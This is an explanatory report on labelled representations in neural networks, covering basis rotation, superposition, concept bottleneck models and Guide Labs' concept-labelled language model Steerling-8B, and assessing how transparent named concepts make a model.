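# Labelling the basis of a learned representation: how transparent does it make a model?

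## What a labelled representation is

A neural network computes with lists of unnamed numbers. A labelled representation is such a list together with a description, in words people understand, of what each number stands for. Researchers add these descriptions to make networks transparent. If every number behind a decision has a name, a person can check what the decision is based on and perhaps change it. Researchers disagree about how transparent the names make a network. Part of the disagreement comes from elementary geometry, because one can write the same state of a model as many different lists, and each list needs different names.

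### From an input to a score

A language model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned list of numbers for each. A stack of layers then multiplies these lists by tables of learned weights, mixes in information from other positions in the text, and passes some of the results through a simple nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list at a given position after a given layer is the network's representation of the input there. It is a vector, usually written h, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Nobody decides what the entries stand for. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and the entries take on whatever values help with that.

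The final step is much simpler. For every token y in its vocabulary, the model has one more vector of weights, W_y. The score of y, called its logit, is the dot product logit = h·W_y, which is the sum of each entry of h multiplied by its matching weight. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, starts from the dot product because a sum can be split into its terms. If the third entry of h is 4 and its weight is 0.5, that entry adds 2 to the score. If the entry also has a name, its contribution begins to look like a reason for the score.

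Researchers usually attach labels to directions. The vector h is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and if it has length one, its dot product with h measures how far the point lies along it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trained model as treating many such directions as properties of the input that matter for its predictions. A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. The entries of h are its coordinates in the basis the software uses to store the numbers. Interpretability researchers also use "basis" loosely for a set with more directions than the space has dimensions, although one can then build a given vector in more than one way. A label is a human-readable description of one direction, and a labelled basis has a label for each.

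Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable paired with a description. The model uses the variable to compute its output, and one can change the variable to change the output. The description is for the human reader and, in their case, consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. The pairing is easy to get wrong. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe such representations as an interface between a machine's encoding and human ideas, and they warn about producing them automatically. For example, software can cut a photograph along its edges into patches that one can compute with, but a patch need not correspond to anything a viewer would recognise.

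### One model, two sets of axes

Take a representation with only two entries, a and b. Suppose a measures how much a text is about sport and b how much it is about money, and suppose the weights for the output word "club" are 2 and 1, so that its score is 2a + b. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The same point has the new coordinates

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

To give the same answers as before, the output layer needs new weights as well. Solving for a and b and substituting gives

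2a + b = (3u − v)/√2.

The two sides agree for every text. Three cases, with rounded coordinates:

| Text | a (sport) | b (money) | u | v | Score of "club" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2 |
| A bank's results | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Story about a transfer fee | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 5 |

No experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two versions apart. But the quantities that need names are now u, which is sport plus money, and v, which is money minus sport. The explanations change too. For the transfer story, sport contributes 2 points and money 3 on the old axes, while on the new ones u contributes 6 and v subtracts 1. So v counts against "club" on the new axes, whereas nothing does on the old ones.

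A label is therefore a claim about a chosen basis, and it can be false. For example, the label "sport" would be wrong for u, because a report of a bank's results raises u exactly as much as a match report does. The label would still look right to anyone who tested it only on the sports pages, where every match report raises u.

Cases like this are why this report distinguishes three terms with similar meanings. Transparency is how well a person who inspects a model can tell how it arrives at its outputs. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

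The example would also work with a different angle or more dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that one can apply any invertible linear map M to a model's word vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different axes. M can stretch as well as turn. Multiplying a by ten and dividing its weight by ten makes the sport reading ten times larger without changing any output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that any quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of the parameterization (the particular numbers used to store the model), not of the model itself. They concede that training produces one particular set of numbers, whose geometry is a fact about that artefact. But to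 claim anything more general, researchers have to show that the geometry recurs across training runs, and Yao, Li and Liu say they rarely do.

Some layers do depend on the choice of axes. A ReLU, for example, acts on each coordinate separately. It leaves the match report unchanged when it is written as (1, 0), but in the rotated version, (0.71, −0.71), it sets the second entry to zero, so the model gives a score of 1.5 instead of 2. Elhage and colleagues call such a layer's basis privileged and reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis encourages training to align concepts with neurons but does not guarantee that it will.

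### Why single neurons often resist naming

If every neuron stood for one concept, people could label a network neuron by neuron. Elhage and colleagues find neurons in image classifiers that respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve, but they find such neurons rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

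Rotation is one reason a neuron can respond to more than one property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with the same 45-degree turn. After the turn, each neuron responds to both properties of the input, but the directions of the two properties stay at right angles and no information is lost. Reversing the turn makes each neuron respond to a single property again.

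Superposition is more troublesome. In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work out, two properties share a single number. Each is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive number is then read as the first property, a negative number as the second, and zero as neither. This reading is wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². When p is 1%, it accounts for about 99% of the variance of each property. However, it needs a nonlinear step (two ReLUs, one for each sign), and no linear reading of the number accounts for more than half of each property's variance.

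Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. They trained a network to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room for this. In n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, a reading along one also picks up a little of its neighbours. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few properties are present at once.

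The two explanations have very different consequences for labelling. If the representation is merely rotated, there is a set of axes that gives each property its own label, and the task is to find that set. Under superposition there are more properties than axes, so no such set exists, and naming every property requires an overcomplete set of directions. Researchers have not settled how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition. Bereska and Gavves list another possible cause, redundancy that arises from noise during training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy networks generalise.

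### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Because single neurons are so unreliable, directions in general became the main candidates to label. The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions, and that a concept is stronger the further the representation extends along its direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace part of its appeal to a 2013 finding that the step from "king" to "queen" in word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as though one direction represented gender. Elhage and colleagues add a mechanical reason for networks to use directions, which is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. These can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to read.

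The evidence depends heavily on what one tests. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test is not one of those the network represents as directions. Lee and colleagues therefore propose limiting each claim to one concept in one model at one layer, on stated data.

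Their survey also describes a study in which researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello. They then tried to recover the position of the pieces from the model's representations with a linear probe, a linear reading fitted to known answers. The probe was right 62–75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, and 99% of the time when it classified them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The model was the same in both tests; only the labels differed. Even 99% accuracy shows only that the representations contain the information, not that the model uses it to produce its output. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers set the variable to a chosen value and observe the output.

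### A space with a Wikipedia article on every axis

Naming every axis of a representation is an older idea than today's language models. *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2007) proposed explicit semantic analysis as a way of comparing texts. The method uses no neural network, and its axes have names from the start because each one is a Wikipedia article. A word's coordinate on an axis is high if the word occurs often in that article and in few others, and the vector for a text is the average of its words' vectors. The method is called "explicit" in contrast to latent semantic analysis, an earlier technique whose axes come from a matrix factorisation and have no names.

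A longer account, *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2014), illustrates how readable such a space is. Discarding short and overly specific articles left 171,332 axes. The headline "Bernanke takes charge" scores high on Ben Bernanke, Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan and inflation, though it mentions none of the last three. "Mouse" alone scores on both the rodent and the computer device, and adding "screen" shifts the scores towards the device. The method's estimates of how related two words are had a correlation of 0.75 with human judgements, against 0.56 for the previous best method. For whole texts, the figures were 0.72 and 0.60. Gabrilovich and Markovitch attributed this success partly to the natural concepts, which they said also made the model easy to explain to users.

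Stein and Anderka (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, tested whether clean concepts explain the Wikipedia space's performance. On the same collection of news texts, with 10,000 axes, their version of the space reached a correlation of 0.784. When they merged ten random articles to make each axis, so that no axis had a single topic, it reached 0.767. Axes made from Reuters news stories, which are not encyclopedia entries about concepts, reached 0.795, and random vectors reached 0.716. Stein and Anderka concluded that clean concepts do not explain the performance. The random vectors are weaker evidence than Stein and Anderka suggest, since comparing plain word counts with no axes added gives 0.717, but the merged articles and the news stories are strong evidence. The rotation example helps explain these results, because the method compares texts by the angle between their vectors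 and rotating the axes doesn't change those angles, so a space can score well on the task whatever its axes are named.

Researchers now disagree about where the names should come from and whether to rely on them at all. Some train a network on named concepts from the start, so that its predictions pass through them; the standard design is the concept bottleneck model. Others search a network for directions after ordinary training and then name what they find. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A third group doubts that any list of named directions can explain a model. The groups disagree about what an explanation has to get right to be faithful, whether predictions depend on what the labels describe or on other information in the same variables, and whether another basis would fit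 the model equally well. They also disagree about whether the names are accurate and whether having them helps people understand and control a model.

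## The case for training a model on labelled concepts

Supporters of training a model on labelled concepts want the named variables to be the ones it computes with. They argue mainly that an explanation added to a finished model can misdescribe it without anyone noticing.

### Why an added explanation can be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to the practice, common in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, of taking a model too complicated for anyone to follow and explaining it with a simpler model fitted to its outputs. The simpler model can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

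Even if an explanatory model matches the original model's outputs, it may rely on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate the outputs of one that uses only age and criminal history.

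Rudin prefers models that people can read directly. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable. The best evidence for this comes from data whose columns already mean something. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and make better predictions. Photographs and sentences are harder because, for example, a pixel means nothing by itself.

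Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that substitute for the whole model. A statement about part of a model can be exactly right, as when Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. So the argument allows for discovering true things about a finished network, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have discovered them. A designer who builds the model out of named variables has less to prove.

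### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to deep networks for images. They imagine a radiologist who uses a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and wants to know whether the grade would change if the model detected a bone spur. An ordinary network has no variable for bone spurs that she could change.

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept, written ĉ = g(x). The second, f, turns those numbers into the output, ŷ = f(ĉ). Because f never receives x, the input can affect the output only through the k numbers. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to k neurons, and train it on examples labelled with the correct concepts c and output y.

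Training uses two losses, which are measures of error that it tries to make small. The concept loss compares ĉ with the annotators' c, and the task loss compares ŷ with y. Koh and colleagues combine them in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the output from the annotators' concepts. The two parts meet only when someone uses the model.
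- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss, where λ is a number the designer picks.

With λ near zero, joint training gives an ordinary network. With a very large λ, it amounts to sequential training.

The concept loss also deals with the rotation problem from the sport-and-money example. In a bottleneck model, rotating the axes would move the first number away from the radiologist's score for the first concept, and the concept loss would rise. The annotations therefore determine one set of axes, at least when λ is large enough for the concept loss to matter.

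### Knees and birds

The knee data consist of 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, and the model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are features such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space at a particular place in the knee. The bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. The bird annotators were not experts and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same concept labels.

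| Model | Knee grade: typical error (RMSE) | Bird species: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds, even the best bottleneck made more mistakes than the standard network. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so ten numbers contain most of the relevant information. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) state the general condition that the concepts must capture everything in the input that helps predict the output. If the concepts leave something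 out, either accuracy falls or the missing information leaks through the labelled variables in ways their labels don't describe.

Koh and colleagues also looked for the concepts after training, by fitting linear probes to the standard network. The probes' typical error on the knee concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck, and on birds they got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3%. So the standard network had not represented all of these concepts as directions that are easy to find later. Even an accurate probe would not show how to change one concept inside the network without disturbing others.

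Another experiment tested whether the models relied on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to bring this benefit.

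### Correcting a concept by hand

Because f uses only the concept values, a person who notices a wrong one can overwrite it and run f again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the annotated ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correction helped on birds too, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts (all the wing colours count as one group), probably in part because the experimenters chose the groups at random.

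The effect of correcting concepts depended on the training method. The independent model had the lowest knee error once all ten concepts were correct, which makes sense because its f had learned from correct values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, putting in the true concepts slightly increased the error. The neurons still had their names, but training had put so little weight on the concept loss that f relied on values that no longer matched the names.

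No radiologist took part in these tests, so the gain from a real one could be smaller. Intervening on the model also doesn't show what effect a treatment would have on a patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

### Making the labels cheaper

The obvious drawback is that someone has to annotate the training images with every concept. Much of the later work tries to avoid this. Knab and colleagues surveyed two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

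*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) converts an already trained network into a concept bottleneck model. The direction for each concept is either learned from a separate, annotated dataset or taken from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and written descriptions in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to a description that fits it. CLIP's text network turns the word "stripes" into a vector, so nobody needs to annotate images for stripes. The concept names come from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday terms and the relations between them. Projecting an image's features onto the concept directions gives its concept scores, and the final predictor uses these scores.

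*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the list of concepts as well. CLIP then scores each image on each concept, and the bottleneck learns to reproduce those scores. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a recent version of the recipe that prompts GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising a class and for things commonly seen around it. A filter then drops concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or only weakly active in the images. All this is very cheap. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports that generating 500 sentences about one class takes about $0.20 and five minutes, or around $40 for the 200 bird species.

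Concepts generated by a language model aren't always good ones. Asking for things seen around a bird invites the same background cues that misled the standard network in the shuffled-scene test. *Language in a Bottle* also needs about 10,000 concepts for 200 classes, according to Tan (2024) in *Explain via Any Concept*. Few people would read a list that long. Tan adds that all these kinds of bottleneck model were less accurate than their black-box counterparts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that GPT-3 can miss important concepts and recommends using human labels, where they exist, for specialised fields such as medicine.

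Specialised models may help with that last problem. For a chest X-ray dataset with no concept labels, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to propose concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to label which X-rays show them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points to another weakness, that a language model may list concepts the image network cannot tell apart. It therefore finds concepts in CLIP's own representations, uses a multimodal model to name each one from the images that score highest on it, and discards names that describe the background. This method is close to finding directions first and naming them afterwards.

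The drawback of this automation is that the labels depend on CLIP rather than on human annotation. In the knee model, "bone spur" stood for something a radiologist had marked on the X-ray, but in a label-free model it stands for whatever CLIP places near the words "bone spur", so the label is only as accurate as CLIP's matching of images to words.

### Concepts in a language model

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, used similar methods for text. Their first kind of model sorts texts into classes, for example Yelp reviews into positive and negative. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class, 248 in total for Yelp, including "overpriced". A sentence-embedding model turns each review and each concept into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the review's score on that concept. Sun and colleagues train a language model with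 a bottleneck layer to reproduce these scores. They then set negative values to zero and fit a linear layer, with few non-zero weights, that predicts the class from the concepts. Scoring the largest datasets, with 560,000 texts each, took about 1.6 hours. Having a language model judge the concepts instead took 8.8 hours for 1,000 texts.

With these scores, the Yelp model was right 93.1% of the time, against 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues raised the Yelp model's accuracy to 98.1% by setting a concept's score to zero, before training the bottleneck, whenever the text belonged to a different class from the one ChatGPT had written the concept for. They call this correction, and it probably does remove many errors, but it also makes the concept scores depend on the text's class. A positive review that complains about the prices gets a zero for "overpriced", so the neuron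 learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from making the neuron's label less true.

Human raters looked at the texts that activated a neuron most and judged how well its label fitted them. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a baseline that combined two earlier methods. This test would probably not reveal the problem with "overpriced", though, because the texts that activate that neuron most would be negative reviews about high prices, which the label fits.

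Sun and colleagues also removed the "overpriced" neuron, and the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as calling the place overpriced. For the rest, either that model missed the complaint or the neuron had been responding to something else.

Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added an unlabelled layer next to the bottleneck in Llama3-8B, an open language model, and fed both into the final layer. The final layer could then learn to ignore the concepts and use only the unlabelled layer. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions useless.

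Sun and colleagues tested the model by setting one concept's neuron to 100 and the others to zero, generating text, and using another classifier to identify its topic. With four news topics, the text was on the chosen topic 85% of the time, against 52% without the adversarial training. With the fourteen categories of an encyclopedia dataset, the figures were 76% and 21%. So a labelled neuron was not enough to control the text's topic, and the training also had to keep the same information out of the unlabelled layer. On three of the four datasets, the text was somewhat less natural than an ordinary fine-tuned model's, as measured by the probability Llama3-8B assigned to it, but Sun and colleagues consider the differences small. The concept sets were also tiny, since these models used each dataset's own classes as concepts.

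### Concepts in a protein model

In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 718 concepts. Proteins suit the method unusually well because the labels are easy to obtain and many of them are not a matter of opinion. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and software can calculate properties such as electric charge directly from the string. Public databases supply other concepts, such as the organism a protein comes from.

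The model learns by filling in hidden letters. It first predicts every concept from a summary of the whole sequence, and each predicted value multiplies a learned vector for that concept. These vectors form what Ismail and colleagues call the known part. Each position in the sequence also has an unknown part for everything else. A single linear layer turns the two parts into scores for the possible letters, so one can calculate what each concept adds to a score by multiplication, as with the dot product in the previous section. The training loss has three terms:

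total loss = letter loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

The third term penalises similarity between the known and unknown parts, to discourage the model from storing the concepts twice.

To test control, Ismail and colleagues hid 5% of a protein's letters, turned a concept up or down, had the model fill in the hidden letters, and recalculated the property. The property moved in the intended direction about 97% of the time in the 24-million-parameter model and 98% in the 150-million-parameter one. In models that receive the concepts as extra input, it did so between 69% and 82% of the time, and the average change was about a third as large. This is better evidence than the news-topic test because a formula measures the result, rather than a second neural network.

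Training on labelled concepts seems to reduce ordinary performance only slightly. On a set of antibodies, the 150-million-parameter concept model had a perplexity of 3.20 (lower is better, and 1 is perfect), compared with 2.97 for an unconstrained model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, the concept model had a perplexity of 2.50 and the standard model ESM2 had 3.01, but this comparison is looser because another team trained ESM2.

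The linear layer also let Ismail and colleagues check the model's weights against known chemistry. Acidic amino acids had negative weights for charge and basic ones had positive weights. Histidine counted more towards positive charge at pH 6 than at pH 7, as expected. In a separate model, they deliberately spoiled the scaling of one concept, aromaticity. The weights for aromaticity came out near zero, which suggested that changing the concept would have no effect, and an intervention confirmed this.

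Ismail and colleagues consider the unknown part unavoidable because no fixed list of concepts contains everything a generative model needs. They also say their third loss encourages a clean separation but doesn't guarantee it, so some information about the concepts can remain in the unknown part.

### Fixing only a few concepts in place

Someone who cares about one dangerous ability may not need to name every other concept in the model. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a direction for a concept before training, pull labelled examples towards it, and leave the rest of the representation unconstrained. They point out that networks become harder to reshape after the early stages of training, which is a reason to anchor the concept at the start.

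Fraser and Wielopolski test the method on colour. A small network compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into a unit vector of four or five numbers, then reconstructs the colour. They assign red to the first axis. For an example labelled "red", the loss includes the term 1 − z·v, where z is the representation and v is the chosen direction. This term is zero when the two line up. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label. The labels were also noisy. In the experiments of an earlier post on the method, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, even pure red received its label only half the time.

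Because red lies along a known direction, v, one can suppress it by subtracting the part of z that lies along v. Doing so raised red's reconstruction error from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network produced grey instead, and left colours such as lime and purple unchanged. Deleting the axis permanently at first ruined cyan as well as red, because training had pulled red towards the axis without keeping other colours off it. Fraser and Wielopolski then added a term that pushed all colours away from the axis, and let only the anchor pull red back. After this change, deletion removed red and left the other six colours they report intact.

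These figures come from the most selective of the best models in 60 training runs, and deletion was noticeably less consistent than suppression across runs. Colours are also about the easiest concepts to choose, since "red" can be defined exactly in numbers, unlike "deception". Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and they don't know how many concepts they could anchor before performance suffers.

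### Where the vocabulary should come from

For a general-purpose model, someone still has to choose the list of names. One proposal in AI safety is to use Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that a team has written by hand over more than 35 years. Cyc has a separate entry for each meaning of a word, so the labels would be less ambiguous than ordinary words. Researchers could also use the database to check the labels. If they link an entry to a variable in a model, the model should be consistent with the facts in Cyc about that entry, such as that air can pass through a screen door. An inconsistency would suggest that the link is wrong. Sceptics doubt that Cyc is worth its price now that language models can produce such knowledge. The proposal also leaves open the hard part, which is how to link the entries to variables.

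The position paper *From Found to Designed* (Shani, July 2026) argues that developers of language models should treat concepts as a design decision, like the choice of how to split text into tokens. Part of the argument is that many directions found after training fail to reappear when researchers repeat the search from a different random start. Shani separates two choices that people tend to treat as one. The first is whether the concepts come from the model's own representations or from an outside source such as a knowledge graph. The second is whether they enter through the training objective, the architecture, the way the model generates text, or an analysis afterwards. Building concepts into the architecture makes them directly editable but requires the most invasive changes. Adding them afterwards requires no such changes but gives the weakest guarantee that the concepts are really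 in the model.

Shani cautions that designers who fix a list of human concepts too early could erase distinctions the model would otherwise have learned, and that a model can have named units without any systematic way of combining them. Researchers also still need a test for whether a model represents a concept or only has a variable that correlates with it. The knee model with λ = 0.01 shows why designed concepts need this test as much as discovered ones do.

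Shani presents no new experiments, and the language and protein models above have at most 718 concepts. Guide Labs has since trained Steerling-8B, a general language model with 33,732 concepts.

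## A language model trained on 33,732 named concepts

Steerling-8B has nearly 50 times as many named concepts as the protein model, and it writes ordinary prose, code and mathematics. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an early version of the design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. The trained model came out in February 2026 with a short announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues published the full report in June.

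Madsen and colleagues argue that training on named concepts lowers a language model's performance by a small, fixed amount, and that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows. They don't claim that people can follow everything the model does. The model uses the named concepts at the last step, where it turns a representation into scores, and the 32 transformer layers before that step have no labels.

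### Building the vocabulary

A general-purpose model needs a much broader vocabulary than wing colours and beak shapes. Madsen and colleagues built their own library, Atlas, from the kind of text the model would learn from. They had considered a published dictionary of 40,000 frequent words, but single words miss ideas that take several words to express. They also considered directions found by sparse autoencoders, but these may not mean anything to a person.

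The researchers sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, with a target length of 150 tokens for ordinary prose and 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral-Small, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For example, a passage on finding rare Pokémon in a video game received tags for its topic ("video games", "shiny mechanics"), its purpose ("how-to") and its tone ("technical"). This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

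Madsen and colleagues then turned each tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall in the same cluster. Mistral-Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. It wrote a label of one to six words and a one-sentence description for each of the others. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The team added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732.

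The library reflects the text it came from. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. More than 3,700 concepts come from analysis, geometry and algebra. Most concepts describe what a passage is about, and few describe what a model might be doing when it writes one.

The full training corpus has 11 billion chunks, so Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller network, the annotator, to assign the labels. They had Mistral-Small rate the annotator's choices on chunks it hadn't seen. Its ratings averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means the connection is weak or tangential. The original tags had averaged 3.62 and the finished concepts 3.50. Mistral-Small was partly rating its own output, but its ratings don't seem inflated, since people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts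 gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's choices, so its variable for a concept represents whatever the annotator tends to label with that concept. The labels in label-free image models depend on CLIP in the same way.

### Splitting the representation

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, beginning with the one it predicts most confidently. For each position, the transformer computes a representation h with 4,096 entries. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three vectors:

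h = k + u + e

The vector k is the named part. A small network reads h and gives every named concept i an activation aᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and k is the sum of these vectors multiplied by their activations:

k = a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + … + aₙKₙ

The model builds u in the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose vectors it learns without labels. In the finished model, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones contribute at each position. The residual is e = h − k − u.

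The output layer takes dot products, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + e·W_y

The named part splits further into one term, aᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y), per concept. One can explain a longer passage by adding up each concept's terms over all the tokens.

The model comes with two other kinds of explanation. One compares each word of the prompt with the mask token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information, to estimate which words influenced an output. The other retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs presented these passages as the data that drove the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the model represents the passages and the output similarly.

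### What the losses do

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with the same weight:

- The language loss measures how badly the model fills in masked tokens. It uses the representation after the split.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't specify a token, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − a′)(1 − a″)…, where each a is the activation at one masked token. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.64.
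- The reconstruction loss trains u to equal h minus the named part that the correct labels would produce. If it succeeded completely, and the model also predicted the labels correctly, nothing would remain for e.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between k and u, to discourage the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones already contain.

The language loss could still push the named variables to carry information their labels don't cover. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the annotator's labels before computing the output, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues. They did this every time at the start of the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens, and half the time later in the run. They reduced the rate to zero during mid-training, a second phase of 150 billion tokens. They also set parts of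 e to zero at random during training to keep the output layer from depending on it too much.

An experiment with a smaller model shows why the replacement matters. A score for how well the concepts' vectors matched their labels stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when the rate fell to zero early in training, but reached about 3.7 when the rate was held at one half. The two versions performed equally well as language models, so nobody could have told from performance that the names fitted badly in the first version, as with the rotated axes for sport and money.

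### Whether the cost grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They found the model size with the lowest loss for each of several fixed amounts of computation, then fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to C^α, where C is the amount of computation. A more negative α means loss falls faster as C increases. Adding the concept module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

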